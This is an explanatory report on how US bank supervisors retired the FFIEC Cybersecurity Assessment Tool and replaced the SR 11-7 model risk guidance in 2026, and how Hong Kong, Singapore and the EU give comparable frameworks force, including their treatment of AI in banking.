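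Mechanical form-filling is the weakest explanation for the CAT's retirement, because one of the replacements the FFIEC named is also a list of 318 statements. Critics of checklists may well be right that the CAT encouraged form-filling.

### Four replacements

| Replacement | Author | Size | How a bank adapts it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 | NIST, a federal agency | 106 outcomes | It writes its own target profile | Free |
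| Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 | CISA, a federal agency | A few dozen goals | It sets priorities using ratings of cost, impact and ease | Free |
| CRI Profile 2.1 | Cyber Risk Institute, an industry coalition | 318 statements | It answers nine questions that place it in one of four tiers | Free |
| CIS Controls 8.1 | Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit | 18 controls, divided into 153 safeguards | It starts with one of three groups of safeguards | Free, with paid software |

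The prices don't include staff time, which is most of the cost. The agencies published estimates of the hours needed to complete the CAT because the Paperwork Reduction Act required them to. Banks have no comparable official figures for the two industry frameworks.

The NIST CSF is the broadest of the four and leaves the most decisions to the bank. NIST has a quick-start guide for small businesses, but a security officer used to checking off the CAT's statements would still have to decide which outcomes matter and how far to pursue each one.

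CISA wrote its goals for organisations that cannot do everything at once. The goals cover part of the NIST framework, and CISA chose them because they counter common and damaging attacks. CISA issued version 2.0 in December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*, this version adds a section on governance and four goals, including one on outside providers with deep access to a company's systems. That goal matters to small banks because they often depend on outside firms to run their main systems. CISA does not present the goals as a comprehensive set of controls, so a bank that used only these goals could have gaps that its examiner would find.

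CISA was also preparing a version for the financial sector, which the FFIEC expected by the end of 2024. In August 2025, less than two weeks before the CAT was retired, Community Banking Connections reported that CISA and its partners were still working on it. Banks therefore had to choose a replacement before one of the suggested options existed.

The CIS Controls are the most technical. The first of their three groups contains 56 safeguards that CIS considers essential for any organisation, and the other two add more for organisations with greater resources or risks. CIS also offers a free method for judging whether a set of controls is "reasonable", a standard close to the "appropriate" safeguards that the interagency information security guidelines require. In *FFIEC CAT Sunset*, an article for banks about the retirement, CIS promoted members-only software and offered up to 20% off membership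 with the code FFIEC20.

The four frameworks overlap heavily, which makes a bank's choice among them less important. CIS published a mapping between its controls and the CRI Profile (2025) five months before the CAT was withdrawn. A bank that has gathered evidence on its computer inventory, for example, can use that evidence under any of the four.

However, none of the four has a direct equivalent of the CAT's maturity levels. A bank that reported "evolving" in four domains last year cannot carry that result forward, and its directors lose a simple way to follow progress. This is especially awkward in Texas, where the Department of Banking still requires state banks to assess their "cybersecurity maturity" every year. The department suggested the same alternatives as the FFIEC but did not explain how to derive a maturity level from them.

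### The CRI Profile

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) Profile began with complaints about repetitive questionnaires. A large bank may answer to several federal agencies, a few states and a dozen foreign governments, and each can ask separately about the same firewalls. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that also commented on the CAT, published the first version of the Profile in 2018. The CRI, a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, then took it over. The institute released an AI framework for financial firms in February 2026.

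According to *The CRI Coalition*, published by the securities settlement company DTCC, the Profile lets a firm use one set of answers to demonstrate compliance with many supervisory texts. Supervisors can also use it to compare similar firms. Its basic unit is the diagnostic statement, a sentence describing a control that the bank either has or lacks. To write the statements, the drafters collected rules, guidance and questionnaires and sorted them under NIST's headings. According to SaltyCloud's *Using the CRI Profile, Complete Guide for Banks and Credit Unions*, they kept a supervisor's wording if it was clear and did not repeat anything else. Where several texts overlapped, they used the simplest and most widely accepted phrasing.

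According to the industry council's slides, FSSCC (2019), the Profile reduced more than 2,300 regulatory provisions to 277 statements and nine preliminary questions, a cut of about 88%. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, covered more of a bank's general technology, its suppliers and its plans for continuing business after a disruption. Palo Alto Networks' *Assessing Cybersecurity Resilience and Efficacy with the CRI Profile* describes that version as condensing more than 2,500 expectations into just over 300 statements. The current version, 2.1, dates from April 2025 and has 318 statements.

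These reductions are real for a global bank but exaggerate the benefit to a small one. The council's slides show sources from Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, but the hypothetical $600 million bank in Texas never had to satisfy Saudi regulators. For that bank, the useful comparison is between the Profile and what it already had, which was the interagency guidelines, its examiners' questionnaire and the CAT.

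A bank starts by answering the nine questions, and its answers place it in one of four tiers according to how much damage its failure or disruption could do. The top tier is for institutions whose trouble would affect one or more whole countries, and the lowest is for those with only local importance. Banks in the top tier respond to all 318 statements, while those in the lowest respond to a little over 200. The Texas bank would almost certainly be in the lowest tier. Its assessment would be less than half as long as the full CAT, but about as long as the 236 statements in the CAT's baseline and evolving levels, the two that mattered most to a bank of its size.

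A bank moves to a higher CRI tier by becoming more important to the financial system, not by improving its security. Stacker's *CRI Cyber Profile* obscures this by introducing the tiers under the heading "maturity levels". The CAT's risk profile depended on the technology a bank used, so a small bank with unusually risky systems would have had a high risk rating under the CAT but could have a low CRI tier. Its managers would have to notice the difference and add controls themselves.

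Supervisors have been friendly to the Profile from the start without committing to it. Around its launch, Julia Philipp, an analyst at the Federal Reserve, told Bloomberg Law the agency was "not going to mandate" the Profile but would welcome information organised that way, according to Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0*. The FFIEC's members listed it as an option in 2019 and again in 2024. On 13 August 2025, two and a half weeks before the CAT's withdrawal, the council hosted a webinar about version 2.1 of the Profile (*Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition*, 2025). It held another on the CIS Controls a week later.

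The bankers' associations describe this support more generously. ABA Banking Journal's *Cyber Risk Institute Updates Cybersecurity Profile* (2021) called the Profile "accepted by the regulatory community". The American Bankers Association, which publishes the magazine, had helped develop the Profile. "Accepted" is fair if it means that an examiner will read a completed Profile, but the agencies have never promised that one will satisfy an examiner.

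In September 2022 the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which had also helped create the Profile, urged the FFIEC to use it. In a letter reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge FFIEC to embrace industry-developed Cyber Profile* (2022), they argued that it would spare banks from "numerous bespoke exams" and give regulators a clearer view of risks across the industry. The two groups also wanted self-assessment to stay voluntary, which is in tension with basing examinations on a shared standard. If examiners organised their work around the Profile, a bank that used another tool would have to translate its results into the Profile's terms, just as banks without a CAT once feared they would have to translate theirs.

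The Profile shows some early signs of becoming a de facto requirement. Vanta's guide *Cyber risk institute profile* acknowledges that the Profile is not mandatory but treats it as a baseline expectation. Vanta sells compliance software, so it has an obvious interest in that description. For now, the evidence that the Profile is still voluntary is stronger, because the FFIEC named several alternatives and no federal agency asked banks to submit a Profile in its notices about the CAT's retirement.

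### What a bank still has to do

In questions and answers issued in September 2024, the CSBS said that banks still had to assess their cybersecurity. It advised them to start looking for a successor to the CAT immediately and to aim to have the new tool in use by 31 August 2025. A bank could keep the CAT, preferably with a supplementary tool, though the CSBS warned that a patchwork of tools would need constant review.

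The Wisconsin Bankers Association's training notice, *Sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool*, told banks that after the withdrawal they "should no longer use the CAT" and should switch in order to comply with regulatory expectations, though no federal agency had written that. A busy compliance officer is more likely to attend a webinar than to read the supervisors' own answers, so a bank can come to believe an expectation is stricter than it is without any examiner's involvement.

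The federal agencies stated the duty to assess less plainly than the states did, but it is still in the interagency guidelines. In *Say Goodbye to the CAT*, an article for banks supervised by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Ryan Merriam (2025) wrote that examiners there still evaluated banks' preparation for cyber threats in line with the guidelines' expectations on risk assessment. The Federal Reserve had offered those banks sessions on the CISA goals, the CIS Controls and the CRI Profile, and Merriam repeated that the Federal Reserve endorsed no particular tool.

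Banks cannot treat any of the replacements as a safe harbour. The Federal Reserve's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024) told supervisors and banks that widely available tools could support discussions with examiners, but that examiners might raise subjects a tool did not cover. It also replaced the 2015 letter announcing that the Federal Reserve would use the CAT in examinations.

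Examiners still ask banks largely the same questions. The OCC's *Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program References* matches each of its examination procedures to other frameworks. For the procedure on how a bank keeps its inventory of devices and other hardware, it lists one CIS safeguard, four CRI statements and three baseline statements from the CAT as covering the same topic. A national bank can therefore show examiners the same inventory it kept for the CAT, and any gaps in that inventory will be a problem under every framework in the table.

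Examiners' materials can also lag behind the frameworks that banks use. The FFIEC cited NIST CSF 2.0 as a reason for dropping the CAT, yet the OCC's *Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Overview* still describes a programme built on the five functions of NIST's earlier version, without the sixth, Govern, which 2.0 added. The FFIEC's technology handbook, from which the CAT's baseline came, also remains in force, and the council revised it in February 2026 only to remove references to reputational risk.

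The Texas bank therefore has more choice over the form of its assessment than in 2015, but it is still about as constrained in whether it can skip one. The 2026 limits on federal findings do not help it much, because its state supervisor still requires an assessment every year.

### The version that survived

The day after the FFIEC announced the CAT's retirement, the NCUA announced that it would continue to support its own version for credit unions, the Automated Cybersecurity Evaluation Toolbox (ACET), as America's Credit Unions reported in *ACET access to continue despite sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool*.

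On 16 September 2025, sixteen days after the CAT's withdrawal, the NCUA released an update to its ACET application. The update renamed the questionnaire the "ACET Maturity Assessment" and matched its statements to NIST CSF 2.0. According to Tandem's *NCUA Releases Updated ACET Application*, it kept all of the CAT's content. The NCUA therefore still distributes the CAT's statements free of charge, although it belongs to the federal council that found the CAT not worth updating. It plans to align future content with standards such as the CISA goals.

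In *ACET and Other Assessment Tools*, the agency calls the assessment "completely voluntary" and says it creates no new expectations. But its *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026) describes ACET as aligned with the Information Security Examination, the programme that its examiners follow. Completing ACET therefore helps a credit union prepare for its examination, which is a good reason to complete it even if no examiner ever asks for the result. Credit unions probably now face more pressure than banks, because their supervisor maintains its own tool and encourages them to use it.

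### Whether higher scores meant better security

Public evidence is too limited to show whether following the CAT for ten years made a bank safer. It includes surveys of how many banks used the tool and estimates of how long it took to complete, but little on whether banks with higher scores suffered fewer or less damaging attacks.

The agencies were in the best position to find out whether the CAT worked. The OCC had set out to complete an assessment at every bank it supervised, and since 2022 banks have had to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. But the agencies declined to release any results and had no plans to publish them for statistical purposes, according to the OCC's *CAT Supporting Statement* (2022). The document estimates that if all 12,781 institutions had completed the CAT, they would have spent about 1.15 million hours a year on it, worth $138 million. The agencies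 did not compare that cost with an estimate of prevented losses.

The NCUA publishes a count of incidents but does not break it down by score. Credit unions reported 588 incidents between May 2025 and April 2026, including ransomware, phishing, ATM tampering and attacks on outside providers. One difficulty with using such a count as a test is that a credit union with excellent controls can still appear in it because someone broke into its software supplier.

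Even with full data, simply comparing attacks at high-scoring and low-scoring banks could mislead. The FFIEC wanted maturity to rise with risk, so the banks with the highest scores should also have been the largest and most attractive targets. They might have reported more attacks even if their security measures had made them much safer. A useful study would compare banks of similar size and risk, use scores recorded before the attacks, and separate the examiners' scores from the banks' own.

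Some of what the CAT measured would be hard to connect to attacks by any method. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CRI Profile Mapping Scope*, part of a project that matches controls to known attack techniques, leaves out the CRI statements on organisational context and risk strategy because they concern management. Many of the CAT's 141 statements on risk management and oversight were of the same kind. A yearly report to the board, for example, may persuade the board to pay for defences that stop intruders, but that effect would be slow and difficult to isolate.

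The same gap in evidence affects the replacements. In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that the federal agencies responsible for critical industries had not collected and reported sector-wide improvements from using the NIST framework. The FFIEC considered the CAT's controls sound, while the states considered the tool inadequate on its own. Both were experienced supervisors judging the tool's content, and neither provided data on attacks. Banks also had no such data when they chose their replacements.

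## Model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, how much to set aside for bad debts and what a rise in interest rates would cost them. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes a poor decision because a model is wrong or a sound model is used for the wrong purpose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing this risk, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Although the guidance was never a regulation, large banks organised staff, software and contracts around it. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a much softer text and promised not to criticise banks for departing from the new text.

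### What the agencies asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The definition included methods that relied on expert judgement, provided that they produced a number.

Suppose a national bank with $60 billion in assets builds a model to predict which credit card customers will default. Under the guidance, its developers would document their data and method and test how the model behaves with extreme inputs. The bank would add the model to a firm-wide inventory, recording its purpose, any limits on its use and the people responsible for it. People with no role in building or using the model would then validate it. If they found serious faults, the bank would be expected to reject the model or tightly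 restrict its use.

Validators first examine whether the model's design makes sense. Once the model is running, they monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change, and compare its predictions with what happened. For example, if the model correctly predicts that 3% of 10,000 new customers will default within a year, and defaults are independent, there is a 95% chance of between about 267 and 333 defaults. A result of 410 would call for an investigation. Defaults are not really independent, because a recession hits many customers at once, so the validators would have to judge how much of the gap to blame on the model. They also track how often staff overrule the model, since frequent overrides suggest that it needs revision.

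The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the card's launch date has the wrong incentives, and a good validator whom the card division can overrule has too little influence. The board or its delegates would approve the bank's model policies and review them every year. Internal auditors would check that staff followed the policies, and the bank would review each model at least once a year.

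Banks could scale these practices to their size and use of models, but the agencies still concluded that "all banks should confirm that their practices conform to the principles". In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve told supervisors to use the guidance when assessing banks. Examiners were therefore involved from the start, whereas the FFIEC offered the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) to banks as a self-assessment.

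The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017 but did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky. The hypothetical Texas bank, with $600 million, could mostly ignore it.

### How the guidance hardened

Binding rules supported only part of the guidance. The Federal Reserve noted in its 2011 letter that some capital regulations explicitly required the banks they covered to validate certain models. The agencies recommended similar treatment for every other model, including many that no regulation mentioned.

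Independent validation needs staff outside the business that uses the model. According to MathWorks' *What Is SR 11-7?*, banks have "invested significant time and capital" in carrying out the guidance. MathWorks sells modelling software and so has a reason to stress the effort, but its claim fits what the agencies asked for. The guidance also became part of professional training, and AnalystPrep's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explains it to people studying for a risk management exam. A validator who learned the job from the 2011 text will probably regard it as good practice whatever its legal status.

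In August 2021, the OCC gave examiners detailed instructions in *Model Risk Management*, a booklet in its examination handbook that has about 50 pages of procedures and control questions. The OCC wrote it partly to help examiners "identify deficient practices" and follow up on them.

Examiners' findings are confidential, so some of the best public evidence of pressure on banks comes from an OCC statement about what its guidance does not require. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" them to validate models every year. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the new guidance, quotes that statement. The 2011 text had asked banks to review each model yearly, but the review could simply affirm earlier validation work. The OCC probably would not have needed to correct the stricter reading unless some banks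 or examiners had adopted it.

The guidance reached software companies through their contracts with banks. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks should "require the vendor to provide developmental evidence" about a model's design and intended use, along with test results. A company selling a credit model to a bank therefore had to prepare much of the same evidence as the bank's own developers. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the federal government to clarify how the guidance applied to banks, non-banks and service providers that use AI. It also wanted banks to be allowed to share supervisory information with their providers in order to answer examiners' requests fully. Examiners were evidently asking some questions that a bank could not answer without its vendor.

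The 2011 guidance does not mention machine learning. In 2021, the OCC wrote in its booklet that some AI "may meet the definition" of a model. It added that risk management should match the risk of the function the AI supports, "regardless of how AI is classified". A bank could therefore gain little by arguing that its fraud-detection system was not a model.

In a 2021 statement on systems for detecting money laundering, the agencies recognised that not all banks had "formalized model risk management frameworks", according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators reviewing money laundering artificial intelligence rules*. The guidance was probably closest to a requirement at large banks, which had many models and year-round examiners.

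### The replacement of 17 April 2026

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued the new guidance together. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, differs from the 2011 text in scope as well as tone.

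| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only a "complex" method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Regular review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
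| Use before validation | If validation was not feasible, for instance for lack of data, and with other controls | In some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
| Inventory of models | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should confirm that they conform | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies still discuss much of the older method, including effective challenge, the same three parts of validation and checks on vendors' models. But they now describe what "sound practice" involves instead of telling banks what to do. The word "should", which occurs throughout the 2011 text, appears only once in the new one, in a footnote about AI.

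The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up loan balances. It also leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as an alarm that flags every cash deposit above a set amount. The OCC had already distinguished such tools from models in its 2021 booklet, so the change is smaller than it looks. But the word "complex" is new, and the agencies did not define it. A bank could reasonably argue that a forecast with two variables no longer counts as a model.

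The agencies generally exclude banks below the $30 billion threshold, expecting them to manage their models through ordinary governance. But they add that the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or with activities beyond traditional community banking.

The agencies withdrew several older documents on the same day:

- the 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve had issued as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12
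- the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the OCC's examination handbook
- the 2021 interagency statement on models used against money laundering
- a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including its appendix.

The FDIC also rescinded its existing model risk guidance, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Examiners could take their questions from the booklet, so its loss may matter more to national banks than the new definition. The OCC announced no replacement in its April bulletin.

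### Whether banks can now ignore it

The agencies write that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote to that sentence, they say they may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from "insufficient management of model risk". KPMG's *Model Risk Management* interprets the two passages to mean that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for deviating from the guidance, but may do so when weak risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a violation.

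The agencies had already made this promise for all guidance in their 2021 regulations, which the footnote cites. It therefore covered SR 11-7 for five years, yet bankers were still asking for relief from SR 11-7 in late 2025. A bank deciding whether to believe the 2026 promise has better evidence in the withdrawal of the examiners' booklet and in the higher threshold for findings that the OCC and the FDIC have applied since November.

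If the $60 billion bank stopped reviewing its card model every year, an examiner could not object to that alone. But if the model then began approving so many bad loans that the examiner could reasonably expect material losses, the missing reviews would become part of the case against the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank had a serious modelling problem. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure, the bank changed its assumptions in April 2022 about how long depositors would keep their money there. The change made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it, and the bank collapsed eleven months later. The stricter guidance, SR 11-7, was in force throughout but did not prevent the problem.

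Some model validation requirements are in regulations, which the agencies cannot repeal through guidance. The OCC's 2021 booklet lists two sets of capital rules that require validation at certain banks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender whose credit scoring system uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor must periodically revalidate the system. These rules cover only particular banks and models, so a bank may be legally required to validate its card model but not its forecast of how many tellers a branch needs.

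Auditors give banks another reason to keep the old practices. A bank's estimate of future loan losses usually comes from models and goes into its financial statements, so its external auditor will want evidence that the models work. Internal auditors test whether staff follow the bank's own policies. If those policies still call for a yearly review, the auditors will report missed reviews until the board changes the policies.

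There is less evidence of pressure from insurers and other business partners. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report in which Gallagher Re and MIT found that the number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. That growth was probably from a very small base. The lawsuits also concern generative AI, which the new guidance excludes, so they are a weak reason to keep validating an ordinary credit model.

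Banks with foreign operations must also satisfy supervisors abroad. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. An international bank may find it cheaper to keep one strict standard than to run a looser one at home.

Policy could also change again, and rebuilding a validation team takes much longer than disbanding one, so a large bank would be wise to keep its validators even if it drops the yearly review and some of the paperwork. A bank below $30 billion with a few ordinary models has much less at stake, and for most such banks the guidance is now optional in practice as well as in law.

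### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does not define either term. Its principles still apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" and to traditional statistical models.

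At the $60 billion bank, a machine-learning model that scores card applicants is therefore in scope, but a chatbot that drafts letters to them and an agent that starts payments are not. Combined systems are harder to classify. If a language model reads payslips and passes an income figure to the scoring model, only the scoring model is covered. A wrong income figure would distort the score, though, and the agencies count input quality as part of a model's risk, so the validators would still have a reason to check the language model's output.

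The bank remains responsible for controlling the excluded systems. In the footnote that excludes them, the agencies write that a bank's existing risk management practices "should guide" its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover, which leaves each bank to decide what is appropriate. The agencies were firmer in 2011 about qualitative methods outside their definition of a model. They wanted banks to put those methods through "a rigorous control process".

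Commentators disagreed about how much freedom this gave banks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, says most took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back. It argues instead that the technology was changing too quickly for a fixed framework, and that existing risk management expectations still apply. The footnote supports the second reading.

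By June 2026, two months after the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic AI, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that it considers more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Some model risk principles "may be instructive" for those systems too, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners could therefore still apply parts of the model risk guidance to the systems that the agencies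 had excluded from it.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In July CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

The agencies made a similar request in March 2021, asking how financial institutions used, governed and controlled AI, what difficulties they had and whether clarification from the agencies would help, according to the CFPB's *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence*. The request imposed no duties, but dealers feared that it could lead to rules that would stifle innovation in modelling, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. The OCC's booklet, with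 its passage on AI, followed five months later, although the agency may already have been preparing it.

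## How supervisors outside the United States give frameworks force

US supervisors called the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) voluntary and left banks to judge how voluntary it was in practice. Some supervisors elsewhere have been more open about requiring compliance. Hong Kong's supervisor requires banks to complete an assessment much like the CAT, Singapore's issues binding notices alongside its guidelines, and the European Union has turned supervisory guidelines into law. Canada and the United Kingdom rely on guidance, as the United States does, but their supervisors have not promised to overlook departures from it.

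### Hong Kong's required assessment

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, announced its Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework (C-RAF) in May 2016, eleven months after the FFIEC released the CAT. It sent banks the details that December in its *Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative* (2016).

Under C-RAF, a bank first rates its inherent risk as low, medium or high, then assesses the maturity of its controls. If its risk is medium or high, it must also arrange a simulated attack that imitates the methods of real attackers. The first two steps closely resemble the CAT. *Cybersecurity for Financial Industry*, a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists C-RAF risk categories with nearly the same headings as the CAT's, and the sample indicators include internet connections, cash machines and branches. C-RAF sorts controls into seven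 domains, compared with five in the CAT.

The HKMA also attached an expected maturity level to each risk rating, which the FFIEC had avoided doing. A low-risk bank should reach baseline, a medium-risk bank intermediate and a high-risk bank advanced. If the hypothetical $600 million Texas bank were in Hong Kong and rated low risk, its managers would know they had to reach baseline. If it were rated medium risk, they would have to reach intermediate and also pay for a simulated attack.

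The HKMA introduced the framework in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | First phase begins, for 30 institutions including all the major retail banks |
| End of September 2017 | Deadline for their risk and maturity assessments |
| End of June 2018 | Deadline for their simulated attacks |
| November 2020 | The HKMA announces version 2.0 after a review |
| January 2021 | Version 2.0 takes effect |
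| March 2023 | Last deadline for assessments under version 2.0, which varied by risk group |

The HKMA's wording became firmer over time. Its *Implementation of Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework* (2018) says the agency had "requested" the first 30 institutions to complete the assessment. By November 2024, its *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024) said all banks "are required to conduct regular assessments". The later document is a statutory guideline under the Banking Ordinance. The HKMA treats such guidelines as minimum standards, and a bank that ignores one may have to show that it still deserves its licence. Even in 2016, banks probably found it hard to refuse a request from the agency that licenses them, but the duty is now written in a public manual.

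The HKMA reviews the completed assessments alongside its on-site examinations and uses its findings to decide how closely to supervise each bank. A bank that reports its own weaknesses can therefore draw closer supervision, as many US bankers feared would happen with the CAT.

Banks have some room to use alternatives. Deloitte's *The Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework 2.0* (2024) lists the use of results from a bank's group or head office among the changes in version 2.0. This helps the local arm of a global bank, which may already have done similar work elsewhere, but not a purely local bank, which has no head office abroad.

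C-RAF is now also linked to legislation. Since January 2026, operators of critical infrastructure in Hong Kong have had legal duties to protect their computer systems, with fines of up to HK$5 million for some breaches. In May, HKMA published its *Sectoral Code of Practice* (2026) for the financial operators it oversees under that law, and the code includes C-RAF among its defined terms.

The HKMA has so far used softer methods for AI agents. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper on the subject in November 2026, but that smaller banks could find the model governance difficult.

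### Singapore's notices and guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) publishes notices, which have legal force and can lead to fines if broken, and guidelines, which describe good practice and can be departed from without committing an offence. But MAS warns, more plainly than US agencies ever have, that how well an institution observes the guidelines may affect MAS's assessment of that institution's risk.

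MAS issued its technology risk guidelines in 2013 and revised them in January 2021. They cover most of a bank's use of computers in fairly general terms. MAS's notices are shorter and more specific. One requires a bank to keep unscheduled downtime on each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months, and to tell MAS about a serious incident within an hour of discovering it. A second notice, in force since August 2020, requires six basic defences, including security patches and multi-factor authentication. MAS had already recommended the main elements of that notice in its guidelines. It made the practices it considered essential legally binding and left the rest as guidance.

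After repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS made the bank hold about S$1.6 billion in additional capital in 2023, then barred it from making non-essential changes to its systems for six months. MAS was responding to outages that customers had noticed, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a bank that ignored a guideline but had no outages. Still, the case suggests why a bank might follow a guideline rather than risk similar measures.

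MAS consulted on AI guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final text on 7 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* says they are meant to complement MAS's older principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including the generative systems and agents that US agencies left out of their model risk guidance six months earlier.

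Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) AI risk management guidelines, financial institutions should have board oversight and risk management systems in place from 7 October 2027, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They have until 7 October 2028 to put in place controls over the life cycle of each AI system and the staff and skills to run them. Each institution decides how best to meet these expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use, and is accountable for the risks of AI it gets from other companies.

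MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents. Meanwhile, it has been working with industry. In March 2026 it published a toolkit for agents and older kinds of AI, written with 24 banks, insurers and other firms (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). In July it announced work with industry on a separate framework of safeguards for agents (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026).

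MAS followed in November with plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. For example, if a customer's agent asks a bank to pay a S$5,000 invoice, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether it may make payments and whether S$5,000 is within its limit. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, noted that many institutions have not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

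The toolkit could become a new de facto requirement. MAS has published expectations without a detailed method for meeting them, and the toolkit, which 24 leading firms helped write, provides one. A small insurer that must satisfy MAS by 2027 will be tempted to adopt it for the same reasons that small US banks adopted the CAT.

Outsiders already describe the guidelines in stronger language than MAS does. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) says firms "must meet" the expectations by October 2027, though MAS uses "should" and some of the expectations have a 2028 date. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but said it contained detailed controls that institutions "must adopt". The law firm expected major compliance work, which is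 likely whether "must" or "should" is the correct verb.

### The European Union's move from guidelines to law

In November 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, issued guidelines on managing technology and security risk, which applied from June 2020. Under the EBA's founding regulation, supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines, and each national supervisor has two months to confirm that it will comply or explain why not. Banks have no equivalent right to opt out by explaining why. Once its supervisor had accepted the guidelines, a bank was in much the same position as an American bank whose examiner works from a handbook.

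The European Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in September 2020, three months after the guidelines took effect. The EU adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Much of the content was familiar, including board responsibility, inventories of systems and regular testing, but it was now directly binding law in every member state, and each state sets the penalties. DORA also gave banks new duties, such as keeping a register of their contracts with technology providers. Banks must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within a day of becoming aware of it.

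The EBA then cut back its own guidelines in February 2025 so that banks would not face two versions of the same duties. US agencies do not routinely withdraw guidance when a rule supersedes it, partly because they seldom turn technology guidance into rules.

DORA also made an optional framework compulsory for some firms. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a method for testing financial firms with simulated attacks, and national authorities could choose whether to adopt it. DORA requires the institutions that supervisors select to undergo such a test at least every three years, under technical standards that follow TIBER-EU. Because this change was made through legislation, everyone could see it happening and lobby against it.

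For AI, the EU mostly went straight to legislation instead of starting with guidance. The AI Act classifies most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and attaches legal duties to them.

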